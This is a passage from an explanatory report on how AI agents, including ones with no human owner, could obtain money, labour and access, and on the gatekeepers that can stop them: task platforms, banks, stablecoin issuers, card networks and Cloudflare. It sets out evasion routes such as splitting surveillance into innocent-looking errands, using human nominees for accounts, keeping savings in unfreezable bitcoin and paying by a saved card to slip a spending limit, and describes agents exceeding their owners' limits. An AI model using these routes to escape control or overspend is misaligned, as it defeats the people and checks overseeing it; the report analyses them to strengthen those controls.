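Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules for flagging postings, based on signs such as requests to create accounts, contact outside the platform, and large numbers of places at low prices. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, and the coders considered 51 of these abusive. RentAHuman did not appear to apply even such basic checks at the time. Postings for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full term.

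The result probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 postings, and the rules have not been tested on any others. Posters also had no reason to disguise what they wanted, and Mehta and Deshkumar expect more sophisticated posters to evade the rules. Simple screening should still stop careless posters, and limits on how many jobs an account can post would slow the others down.

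Screening is harder when the abuse is spread over several jobs. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes how an agent could divide the surveillance of a person into harmless-looking errands without any worker knowing the purpose. The platform is better placed than any worker to connect the errands, because it can see which account posted them. But it would have to look for the connection, and RentAHuman has a team of three, according to its backer Y Combinator. If one platform becomes strict, posters can move to another. *Bad Job*, a US Federal Trade Commission study by Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, noted that abusive tasks may be relatively more common on smaller platforms.

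RentAHuman can refuse people. When the lawyer signed up from Iran, it replied that jobs were not available there. JURIST also reports that payments go through ordinary cards and bank transfers. An agent can use its owner's card, but an agent without an owner would first need a card or account of its own. Only 13 of the 303 postings in February quoted a price in cryptocurrency.

### Whom the law can reach

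The law mainly deters intermediaries who know what they are doing, because criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The three men who lent their identities knew that the real workers were overseas, but someone who answers a CAPTCHA or photographs a building may not know what the task is for. Such a worker may be innocent but can still be a useful witness. US authorities often send suspected money mules a warning letter before considering charges, which makes it harder for the recipients to claim ignorance later.

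Intermediaries are also easier to catch than the people who direct them. Prosecutors convicted Chapman, but most of the North Korean workers remained out of reach. If an unattached agent gave the orders, prosecutors could struggle even to charge the intermediary with conspiracy, because US federal law requires an agreement between at least two people and an agent is not a person. An intermediary who lied to a bank or an employer could still face a fraud charge.

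Punishment can come long after the benefit. Chapman's scheme ran for about three years before investigators searched her home, and the three men's arrangement lasted about as long. The prospect of the nominee eventually going to prison might not deter an agent that needed a bank account for only a week. The nominee has reason to worry about prison but may not expect to be caught.

### Suspicion and cheating

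Workers do not always ask what a job is for. Pérez Colomé describes a RentAHuman posting that paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The advertisement gave no reason, but somebody did it. The TaskRabbit worker asked an awkward question only after opening the account and solving a puzzle, and he accepted the answer. Persistence can also backfire. When the *WIRED* reporter hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, the agent that had offered it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which he found off-putting.

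Labelling agents accurately would help workers who object to working for one. It would do less to stop workers who are willing to do so if they are paid, and the applications for openly suspicious jobs suggest that there are many of them.

A dishonest intermediary is also a danger to the agent. The TaskRabbit worker knew the password to the account he had opened. A nominee can usually go further and ask the bank to lock everyone else out, because the bank recognises the nominee as the customer. An agent with no legal identity cannot sue to recover the money, and a criminal principal would be reluctant to. Escrow protects a buyer who wants one photograph, but it doesn't ensure that a nominee will stay honest for the next year.

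The North Korean cases suggest that this temptation is an unreliable safeguard. The three men forwarded the vast majority of the salaries, perhaps because a continuing income was worth more to them than a single theft. An agent could likewise pay a nominee monthly and keep the account balance low.

Gatekeepers can count how often the same person, device or address comes up, which helps against nominees as well as fake identities. They can also ask the named person to appear again when more is at risk. Neither measure is certain to expose a cooperative nominee, who can appear whenever the bank asks. Counting works best when gatekeepers share what they know. More than 90 laptops in one house would have alarmed any employer, but an employer that had sent one laptop there had no way to see the others.

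## Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

An agent with no bank account and no nominee to open one can still hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which software can create without anyone's permission. Spending the money is harder, because most sellers are companies that can turn an agent away, and most of them want to be paid in a token that its issuer can freeze.

### Why a wallet needs no identity check

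A wallet is a private key, a very large random number that its holder keeps secret. Software calculates a public address from the key, and anyone can send tokens to that address. To spend them, the holder uses the key to sign a transfer. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough tokens, but they do not check who signed. A program can create a wallet just by picking the number, without the approval a bank must give to open an account.

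An agent can create thousands of wallets this way, but they all start empty. Its principal has to send it tokens, or it has to earn them from someone who pays in tokens.

In a hosted wallet, a company holds the key and signs for the customer, so it can refuse to sign, much as a bank can refuse a transfer. Whether anyone can intervene against an agent therefore depends first on who has a copy of the key. If only the agent has one, nobody else can stop it from signing, but a principal who kept a copy can empty the wallet.

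### Brian Armstrong's argument

On March 9, 2026, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, predicted that there would very soon be more AI agents than humans making transactions, and that the agents would use crypto. According to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026), he reasoned that agents cannot pass know-your-customer checks but can have a crypto wallet. Coinbase stood to gain if he was right, because a month earlier it had launched Agentic Wallets, built on x402, a payment protocol Coinbase also created.

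Armstrong is right about wallets, but he is right about banks only if the agent wants an account in its own name, since an agent can already operate a company's account or use its principal's card. His argument therefore applies best to an unattached agent, which has access to neither. An agent that gets its wallet through Coinbase's tools still faces a gatekeeper, because Coinbase could stop serving it.

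Whether agents will "therefore" transact in crypto depends on what sellers accept and on who else can stop the payment.

### An x402 payment, step by step

The protocol is named after "402 Payment Required", a response that web servers have long been able to send but have rarely used for payments. Suppose a sales agent wants to buy a business contact from a data company for one cent. The steps below follow Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (2025).

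| Step | What happens | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks the seller's server for the contact | The seller can block the agent |
| Price | The server replies with the price and the address to pay | The seller can decline to quote one |
| Signed payment | The agent signs an authorisation for one cent and sends it with a second request | A wallet company can decline to sign, if it holds the key |
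| Settlement | A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee | The facilitator can decline, and the transfer fails if the token's issuer has blocked either address |
| Delivery | The server sends the contact and a confirmation | The seller can keep the money and send nothing |

An exchange can refuse to convert money at either end of a payment. The agent's principal may need one to turn dollars into tokens, and the seller may need one to turn the tokens back into dollars.

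None of these five steps requires anyone to identify the agent. Cloudflare presents this as an advantage, because buyers and sellers can deal with each other without accounts or subscriptions. But some of the companies involved would be easier to replace than others. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies 30 facilitators on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that three facilitators process the bulk of the volume, but a seller whose facilitator turned an agent away could switch to another or submit the transfer itself. Replacing the token's issuer would be much harder. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) calculates that 99.6% of the value sent through x402 was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle.

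Blockchain records do not show how often facilitators and wallet companies refuse an agent, because the payments they reject never reach the blockchain.

An agent's developer can require a person to approve each payment. Cloudflare's sample software can ask for confirmation or pay automatically. The cost of a person's time is a strong reason to let the agent pay automatically. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that each manual confirmation takes 3 to 10 cents' worth of a person's time, valued at $25 an hour, so approving the one-cent contact would cost several times its price. Hodge, who works for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, adds that such payments are too small to trigger most alerts based on value and too numerous for alerts based on count. The simplest limit is the wallet's balance, because an agent cannot spend more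 than its principal has put in.

Cloudflare has also proposed a version of x402 in which the seller adds up an agent's purchases and charges for them later, possibly to a card or bank account. The seller would have to recognise the agent, and someone would have to hold the card or account. A website that supports x402 may therefore still reject an anonymous wallet.

### How much agents spend

Coinbase's protocol had processed more than 50 million transactions by the time of Armstrong's post. That number is a poor measure of demand because the facilitator pays the network fee, which lets someone send the same dollar back and forth between their own wallets at almost no cost.

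Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026. They traced where each payer's money came from and where each seller's money went. In 21% of the payments, which carried 54% of the value, a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. Another 64% of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets. These could be artificial trading or a wallet company moving money between its own customers, so the researchers classified them as internal rather than artificial.

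Genuine demand could therefore be anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a seller the researchers could match to a named service, and the upper figure is everything they could not show to be fictitious. They also calculated that anyone could have reproduced all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in network fees.

Hodge estimated how much of the money came from AI agents. He began with $52.7 million sent over three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. An agent and a scheduled script leave the same record, so he used two tests. The generous test counted payers whose amounts were small and varied. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents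 or payments to more than one seller. The share that appeared to come from agents was between 0.6% and 7.5%.

Visa and a16z crypto, which both have a stake in these payments, also published estimates. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted figure of about $15 million since May 2025. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, covers a single 30-day period. The firm invests in cryptocurrency and has no obvious reason to make the market look small.

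| Estimate | Payments covered | Recorded | After removing suspect payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million looks like agents |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025 | Not given | $15.0 million |
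| a16z crypto | 30 days | $3 million, against $24 million reported elsewhere | $1.6 million |

The methods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable, but none of them indicates a large economy. The trend does not support Armstrong's prediction either. CryptoSlate reports that adjusted monthly volume peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and had fallen 77% by May 2026, which works out to about $1.2 million. By Hodge's count, the number of agents also fell after peaking in the middle of the year.

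These figures could miss some agents. Hodge's tests classify an agent as a script if it always buys the same thing at the same price, and the estimates all exclude tokens that agents send directly without x402. The distinction between agents and scripts may matter less to a gatekeeper than to a market analyst. Gong would count even a simple script as a financial agent if it can move assets under delegated authority.

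A small market can still be big enough for one agent. Hodge estimates that agents move about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. That amount would support roughly 60 to 130 agents at the $85 a month calculated earlier for an agent that pays for its model by the amount of text, if their model hosts accepted crypto. The volumes are therefore good evidence that most agents don't pay in crypto yet, but they are little help in judging whether an unattached agent could get by on it.

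### What a wallet can buy

The available goods are mostly digital and useful to software. According to a16z crypto, Firecrawl sells web scraping for one cent per query, Browserbase sells remote browser sessions, and Freepik sells image generation. Another service resells business data from several providers for a few cents per request. An agent can also rent some computing power with tokens, and a few people accept tokens for odd jobs.

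Many of the services advertised to agents are little used or do not work. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings on Base in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, but these led to only 811 different payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 replied with a working request for payment. A catalogue is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could buy, and a one-cent purchase is a cheap way to check whether a service works.

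Shops, landlords and electricity companies mostly want ordinary money. Some businesses accept cryptocurrency for gift cards that an agent can use at large retailers, but the agent then needs an account with the retailer and a delivery address.

### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

The issuer of a stablecoin usually controls the blockchain program that records who owns the tokens. Circle's USDC and its larger rival, Tether's USDT, both have a blocklist. Once Circle adds an agent's address to its list, that address can't send or receive USDC. The agent can still use its key to move other tokens in the same wallet.

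This power differs from a bank's because the issuer does not have to approve the customer first. Circle verifies the businesses that buy USDC from it or redeem it for dollars, but the tokens can then pass through any number of wallets whose holders it has not verified. It acts in response to something like a court order or a police request. A victim is likely to complain about an agent that steals, but Circle may never learn of one that earns $85 a month by writing product descriptions.

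A freeze also applies only to an address, so the agent can immediately create another wallet, though it cannot move the frozen money there. The harm to the agent therefore depends on how much money it kept at the frozen address and how quickly it could earn more.

### What US and EU law requires

Cryptocurrency laws mainly regulate companies that hold, issue or exchange tokens for others, so they leave a gap when an AI agent creates its own wallet.

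| Business | Main duties in the US | Main duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Hold full reserves, run a money-laundering programme, and be able to block or freeze tokens when the law requires it | Be licensed as a bank or electronic-money institution, and redeem tokens at face value |
| Exchange or hosted wallet | Register with FinCEN, verify customers and report suspicious activity | Get a licence, verify customers, and pass on the payer's and payee's details with each transfer |
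| Maker of software for wallets whose users hold the keys | Generally no duty to identify users | Generally no duty to identify users |

The American duties on issuers come from the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes full effect by January 18, 2027. Under the law, a company can issue payment stablecoins in the US only if it can freeze them, so Circle could not drop its blocklist to please customers who dislike it. The EU's licensing rules come from its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Its provisions on stablecoins have applied since June 2024, and those on exchanges since December 2024.

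A separate EU regulation on transfers comes closest to covering the agent's own wallet. When a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and a wallet that no company controls, the exchange must check whether the customer controls that wallet. The check is on the customer, so if a principal sends tokens to an agent's wallet, the exchange learns about the principal. The check does not apply when two agents pay each other directly, because no exchange is involved.

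An agent that wants ordinary money must go through one of these regulated businesses. It can use its principal's account at an exchange, but an agent without a principal would need a false identity or a human intermediary. Exchanges' checks sometimes fail. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Binance address that the US Treasury linked to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel had received more than $700,000, nearly all of it from accounts at Coinbase. Other traffickers' money flowed to accounts at the exchange OKX. These cases involved people backed by criminal organisations. They show that suspect money can pass through exchanges, which is easier than opening an account without a person to name as its holder.

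### The Binance theft

The largest test of the power to freeze came on October 29, 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. People ran the operation, which the FBI attributes to a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made any of the decisions. But like an unattached agent, the thieves had to find a way to keep and use tokens when no bank or exchange would knowingly serve them.

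Most of the $6.36 billion stolen from Binance left in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Together they froze about 28% of the total within 40 minutes, which is very fast for two companies but slow for software. The issuers froze more as they found it. The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reports that Tether had frozen nearly $1.57 billion by the next day.

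Most of the rest was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites Elliptic figures showing that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack on November 22.

| Elliptic's figures, November 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Still in wallets linked to the attack | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| The rest, moved elsewhere | About $1.2 billion | 19% |
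| Total stolen | $6.43 billion | 100% |

The shares are approximate, since the prices of bitcoin and ether change daily and other firms put the total slightly lower.

The thieves had also converted about $175 million into bitcoin by November 7, putting it out of the issuers' reach, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). By late November more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a network for swapping tokens between blockchains, though some of it may have passed through more than once, according to iFynx's *Where Is the $6.3B Stolen From Binance?* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Another $342 million had gone through a coinjoin service, which combines many people's bitcoin in one transaction to make the money harder to trace.

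A request to block transactions has little force when the people running a permissionless service earn money from those transactions and have promised users not to block them. THORChain's website says it doesn't censor transactions or run know-your-customer checks. On October 31 the FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked crypto businesses, including the people whose computers run THORChain, to block them. The swaps continued, and TRM Labs estimates that they brought the network as much as $1 million in fees.

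Freezing the money was also much easier than returning it. On November 12 the FBI said it had seized more than $1.2 billion, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). Eleven days later prosecutors were still asking a court for ownership of $1.1 billion in frozen USDC, probably much of the same money. Marquez (2026) explains in *Binance Hack* that Circle can block the tokens but has no technical way to move them out of the thieves' wallets. Circle has agreed to issue replacement tokens to the US government if the court approves. The first major recovery, in December, was $28 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026), which is less than half a percent of the loss.

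Whether the victim ever recovers frozen tokens matters a great deal to Binance but very little for controlling an agent, which cannot spend them either way.

The 44% is probably a high estimate of what issuers would freeze in an ordinary case. Binance noticed the theft immediately, the addresses were public, and the FBI and every major analytics firm were looking for the money. The figure also depends on which assets the thieves found. If Binance's wallets had contained only bitcoin, the issuers could have frozen nothing until the thieves exchanged it for stablecoins.

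### Holding tokens that nobody can freeze

An agent could keep its savings in bitcoin or ether, as the thieves did. No company can block these coins, but a sharp fall in their price could leave the agent unable to pay for its next month of computing power. A few smaller stablecoins also have no blocklist, but sellers rarely ask for them. Nearly every merchant in the x402 catalogue wants USDC, so the agent would have to exchange some of its savings before each purchase. Circle could still freeze that USDC, and the seller could still refuse the sale.

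Savings in cryptocurrency and stablecoins are also easy to trace. Blockchains publish every transfer, and exchanges check incoming tokens against lists of suspect addresses, such as the FBI's list. They may hold up a deposit linked to stolen money even if the depositor had nothing to do with the theft. This screening makes tokens with a known criminal history worth less to whoever holds them, but it doesn't affect tokens that an agent earned honestly.

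Large sums are much harder to cash out than small ones. Almost a month after the theft, researchers thought the launderers were only getting closer to turning some of the $6.3 billion into ordinary money, and TRM Labs expected the process to take months or years. Someone selling $1,000 worth of bitcoin attracts far less attention. An agent that pays for its model, data and servers in tokens may not have to sell any, so it is useful to check which of the things it needs can be bought only by card or bank transfer.

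## Credentials for agents that identify themselves

Agent credentials let a website find out whose agent it is dealing with and what the owner has allowed it to do. Unlike bot detection, which tries to establish whether a visitor is a machine, credentials are for agents that openly identify themselves. They therefore work only with agents whose operators want gatekeepers to recognise them.

### How a website checks a signature

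Many bots send a name in the user-agent string, but any program can copy it. Websites also keep lists of the network addresses that known bots use, but these are unreliable for agents on rented servers because the addresses belong to the cloud company. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a stronger method, known as Web Bot Auth.

The company that operates an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It publishes the public key at a fixed web address and gives the agent the private one. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends to a website, and attaches the public key's address. The site fetches that key, keeps a copy for later visits and checks the signature. It can then admit, slow down or block all traffic signed with keys from that address.

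The operator doesn't need to contact the site beforehand, and nobody has to approve the key. The site recognises the operator by the web address, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation.

A valid signature proves that its creator held the private key matching a public key published at the address, but the sender may only have copied the signature. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can set up a website, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If sites block that address, the fraudster can switch to another.

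A site also learns little about the user from the signature. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify individuals, because sites could use them to track people, so an assistant's customers will normally all share its operator's identity. When the man's agent mistakenly orders the $900 printer, the signature is valid, and the marketplace can learn which company's assistant placed the order but not that he set a $200 limit.

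The operator decides how much a signature covers. It must cover at least the name of the website. If it covers only that, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An operator can also sign the particular page and the contents of an order, but neither is required. Anyone relying on signatures as a record of what an agent did should check whether they cover the contents of the order.

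### Standards status and use

The September 2026 text of Web Bot Auth is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The draft is intended to become a standard, but it expires on March 5, 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It uses the signature format in RFC 9421, which is already a published standard. Meunier, who works for Cloudflare, and Major, who works for Google, are writing the draft, and both companies have a large influence on web traffic.

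Some companies already use the protocol, though it is not final. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Meunier and Major mention deployments that still use an older form of the protocol. Software for signing and checking requests is publicly available. But the number of agents that sign is a poor measure of adoption, because a signature affects an agent's access only at sites that check it and act on the result.

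### Registering with Visa and Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses the same signature format as Web Bot Auth but is more selective about whose keys it accepts. Shops check each signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent also indicates whether it wants product details or wants to buy. It can pass on payment data and tell the shop whether the customer already has an account there. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, each signature works only once, so a copy of an old request should be useless.

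A company that wants its agent to pay with customers' cards has to join a second programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce. Visa asks for the company's legal name, website, location and contact address, and either a business number, such as a tax number, or details of its account with a bank that processes card payments. None of the required fields describes the AI model. Visa also requires certification and security checks before the company can handle real payments. Registration is therefore better evidence of who supplies an agent than of how it will behave.

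Small developers can join through an "agent enabler", a company that holds the Visa identifier and connects other companies' agents. Visa requires the enabler to state in each request which of those companies it is acting for. This arrangement makes registration easier, but Visa then depends partly on how carefully the enabler chooses its clients.

Each customer then enrols a card. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number for use with that agent, so the agent does not have to store the real one. The customer's bank may ask for a one-time code or a confirmation in its app. The customer also creates a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to their phone or computer, which they typically unlock with a fingerprint, face or PIN. If this step fails, the agent cannot submit a purchase instruction for that customer unless Visa has approved an exception.

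*Legal Context Protocol* describes Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, in similar terms, listing agent registration, card tokens made for agents, and Web Bot Auth for recognising agents. This is a third party's summary, but Mastercard has published its own specification for the next step, which is proving what the buyer asked for.

### An $80 order under a $100 limit

Suppose a mother asks an agent to buy school supplies for no more than $100. The agent finds everything on her list for $80.

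Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) shows how this works with Visa, which owns Cybersource. The mother confirms her identity, and the agent submits her instruction with a description, an expiry time and a "decline threshold" of $100. It receives a reference number for the instruction and shows her what it has found. She picks the $80 basket and a card. The agent requests the payment details, quoting the reference number, the shop and the $80 total, then pays and reports that the purchase is complete. In this version she approves the basket herself, so the limit is a second safeguard.

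Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, also has a mode in which she need not be present. It links three signed records.

| Record | Who signs it | What it establishes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The provider of her card credential | Which key on her device belongs to her | About a year |
| Instruction | Her device | The $100 limit and which agent may use it | 24 hours to 30 days |
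| Purchase | The agent | The $80 payment and the basket | About 5 minutes |

The card network can check that each record leads to the next and that $80 is within the limit. The shop receives the signed basket, the network receives the signed payment, and a shared code proves that the two belong together. The network does not need to see which pencils she bought. If she wants to approve the final basket, her device signs the exact purchase and the agent only passes that approval on. The approval lasts about 15 minutes.

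Suppose the agent chooses a $120 basket instead. With Visa, the total exceeds the decline threshold, so the request should fail. With Mastercard's system, the agent can sign the $120 payment, but Mastercard can see that the mother approved no more than $100 on her device. The agent cannot change that figure without the device's key. This is an improvement on the printer case, where neither the marketplace nor the card issuer knew about the limit.

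The limit would not stop every mistake.

| What the agent tries | Should the $100 limit stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $80 for the items on her list | No | The order is within the limit |
| $120 for the items on her list | Yes | The order is over the limit |
| $80 for the wrong items | No | The amount is still allowed |
| Two orders of $80 | Only if the limit covers total spending | Each order is under $100 |
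| $120 on the ordinary card saved in her shop account | No | The limit applies to the agent's token |

Wrong items are hard to catch because a request like "a blue backpack for a seven-year-old" is much harder to check than a price. Mastercard's specification lets software enforce the amount and the seller, but treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. Cybersource makes product details optional when the agent requests payment.

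For repeated orders, someone has to keep a running total. If an agent may spend $300 a month on groceries and has already spent $250, a $70 order would exceed the limit, but this is only apparent if someone has counted the earlier orders. The *Payment Mandate* in AP2, a Google payment protocol that Mastercard's design is meant to work with, has separate settings for the range of a payment and the total budget.

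The saved card is the easiest gap to overlook. An agent in the mother's browser may be able to pay with the card saved in her shop account, which has no $100 limit. A careful tester would therefore try the $120 purchase with every payment method the agent can reach.

It would also check how the limit can change. Cybersource's guide requires an agent that updates an instruction to supply the method, result and time of an identity check. The identifier from the passkey is required for cancelling an instruction but optional for updating one. This may only be a quirk of a pilot programme's documentation, but raising a limit should require at least as much proof as cancelling a purchase.

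### Who pays for a mistake

Mastercard's specification does not cover dispute resolution, but its announcement of the system, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), describes the signed records as an audit trail that everyone can use in a dispute. A shop can also ask for extra confirmation before completing an agent's order.

When Fortune asked Mastercard who would be responsible if an agent made an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, the company pointed back to Verifiable Intent and did not specify who would pay (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). It did say that agents' purchases would have the same protections as other card purchases. Cybersource says payments approved with a passkey can qualify for a "liability shift", which usually makes the card issuer, rather than the shop, bear the loss from some kinds of fraud. The customer's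 own liability depends largely on the law on unauthorised payments, discussed earlier.

The records would still affect disputes, though not always in the customer's favour. If a $120 payment somehow went through, the mother could show that she had approved only $100. If the agent spent $80 on the wrong supplies, the same record would help the shop, because it would prove that she had let the agent spend up to $100 but not that she had wanted different supplies.

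The card networks are also trying to agree on a common record. EMVCo, which writes technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework on September 1, 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shared service where banks and shops could look up a customer's instructions before, during and after a payment. The service could also keep the running total that a single payment record lacks. The draft is not binding, and the public comment period ended on September 30.

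### Know-your-agent checks

Know your agent (KYA) is a loose name for checks on who is behind an agent and what it may do. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard announced a joint KYA framework on September 10, 2026. According to Forkast, it aims to let one network trace an agent's operator on another, to set common certification requirements and to monitor transactions continuously. EMVCo says only that it may include KYA in future publications, along with a marker showing that an agent made a payment.

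KYA is a voluntary arrangement among companies that would like agents to spend more, unlike the know-your-customer rules its name evokes, which are law and which banks can be penalized for ignoring. Its value as a control will depend on how often the companies refuse to certify an agent or withdraw a certificate, and there is no record of that yet. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) applies the term to software with which a company scores and logs its own agents, so a product with that label may not involve an outside check.

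If operators become traceable across networks, an agent that cheats shops under one scheme would find it harder to start again under another. This would help against the false companies and nominees described earlier only if the certifier checks who is behind the registered name.

### How many shoppers would delegate

On September 17, Mastercard launched a virtual card that an agent can use without asking its owner before each purchase. The owner can still cap spending, restrict the agent to certain shops or require approval. Few shoppers seem ready to give up that approval. Sataua cites a survey in which only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions they had set. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying on their behalf.

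The survey was commissioned by ACI Worldwide, a payments company, and covers only fashion, where size and taste make mistakes likely. People may be more willing to let an agent buy printer paper. But if most shoppers keep approving their purchases, their own judgement will do more than anything in the credential to catch the wrong school supplies. The 7% matter more for control, because the card limit may be the only check on their purchases before payment.

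### Cloudflare's defaults since September 15

A website can refuse an agent that has proved its identity. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than 20% of web domains, changed how its customers' sites treat AI traffic by default on September 15, 2026. Its announcement, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker), divides this traffic into search, training and agents. By default, Cloudflare now allows search crawlers, but it blocks training crawlers and agents on pages that display advertisements.

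The new defaults apply to domains that join Cloudflare from that date. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that free accounts would also switch unless their owners opted out beforehand. Any owner can choose a different setting, but people often leave defaults unchanged, so Cloudflare's settings will probably stay in place on many small sites.

Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Amazon's complaint about sponsored products rests on a similar concern. Under this reasoning, which pages an agent can use depends on where a site puts its advertisements. The man's agent might be unable to read a printer review funded by advertising but still be able to buy a printer, since checkout pages usually carry no advertisements.

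Cloudflare used to admit bots with its "Verified" label by default. Now the label only makes a bot eligible, and the site's setting for that type of traffic decides whether it gets in. A site can therefore refuse an agent for being an agent, even if it signs every request correctly and qualifies as verified.

The setting can only block agents that Cloudflare recognises. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* puts both chatbots that fetch a page for a user and agents that operate a browser in the agent category. A chatbot that signs its requests is easy to recognise, but an agent running in a person's everyday browser may not be. The default is therefore likely to block agents that identify themselves more often than those that don't.

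### How quickly someone can withdraw a credential

One case for credentials is that somebody can take them away. Who that is, and what the agent loses, depends on the credential.

| Credential | Who can withdraw it | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published key | The agent's operator | The ability to sign as that operator |
| Verified status | Cloudflare | Access to sites that admit only verified agents |
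| Registration with a card network | The network | Payments through that network's agent programme |
| Card token | The network or the card issuer | Payments with that card |
| Purchase instruction | The customer | That purchase |

Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. If a thief copies an operator's private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its website, and other sites keep accepting signatures until they refresh their saved copies. In the draft's example, a copy lasts a day, so a site that saved the key just before the operator removed it could accept the thief's requests for almost another day, long enough for software to place many orders. Payment credentials can be quicker to withdraw because the network checks them when the agent pays.

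Losing Cloudflare's verified status affects an agent at many sites at once, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". That risk should deter a company with a reputation and paying customers. An operator that can start again under a new name has less to lose, and an unattached agent has no operator to worry about reputation.

Revocation also requires somebody to notice a problem, whereas an expiry date works even if nobody is watching. Under Mastercard's draft, an instruction that lets an agent buy on its own lasts 30 days at most. If the man with the small online shop stopped signing in at the beginning of October, an agent that depended on such instructions would lose its authority to buy by early November. An agent using a company card with a monthly limit could keep buying for as long as the account held money. For abandoned agents, a short expiry period may therefore be a better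 safeguard than a good revocation system.

### Wider reach and fewer gatekeepers

Credentials also help agents gain access to merchants that would otherwise block them. Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes a design that merchants can adopt with little integration work and mentions more than 175 million locations that accept Visa. If even a small share of those locations accepted registered agents, the agents could buy from far more sellers than they can now. An agent with a valid token could also make mistakes at more sellers, and a thief who took control of the agent would have the same access.

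Giving a registered agent access is reasonable when its owner is attentive, since the access comes with a payment limit and a record. It is less attractive when the agent is validly registered but can't be trusted. A shop that relaxes its fraud checks for registered agents would be assuming that software will behave well because its supplier is known.

A few companies would also gain power. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own EMVCo, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide told Fortune that the networks are in a "land grab for infrastructure standards" that could keep commerce in their systems for decades. Cloudflare helps write Web Bot Auth, decides which bots are verified and sets the default for whether sites admit them. It also hosts other companies' automated software, so its decisions can affect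 its own customers' competitors.

Concentrating decisions in a few companies makes it easier to stop a known agent everywhere, because one decision by Visa or Cloudflare affects many shops or sites. It also means that one mistaken or self-interested decision can shut out an honest developer. Web Bot Auth reduces this danger because anyone can publish a key without approval. But a small site is unlikely to judge thousands of operators itself, so it will probably rely on a list kept by a company like Cloudflare.

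Whether credentials strengthen control overall depends on how sites treat agents without them. If sites block those agents, registered agents gain access in exchange for accepting limits and having traceable owners. If unregistered agents can still enter, credentials mainly make access more convenient for the agents that were already easiest to govern.

### Unsigned agents that resemble people

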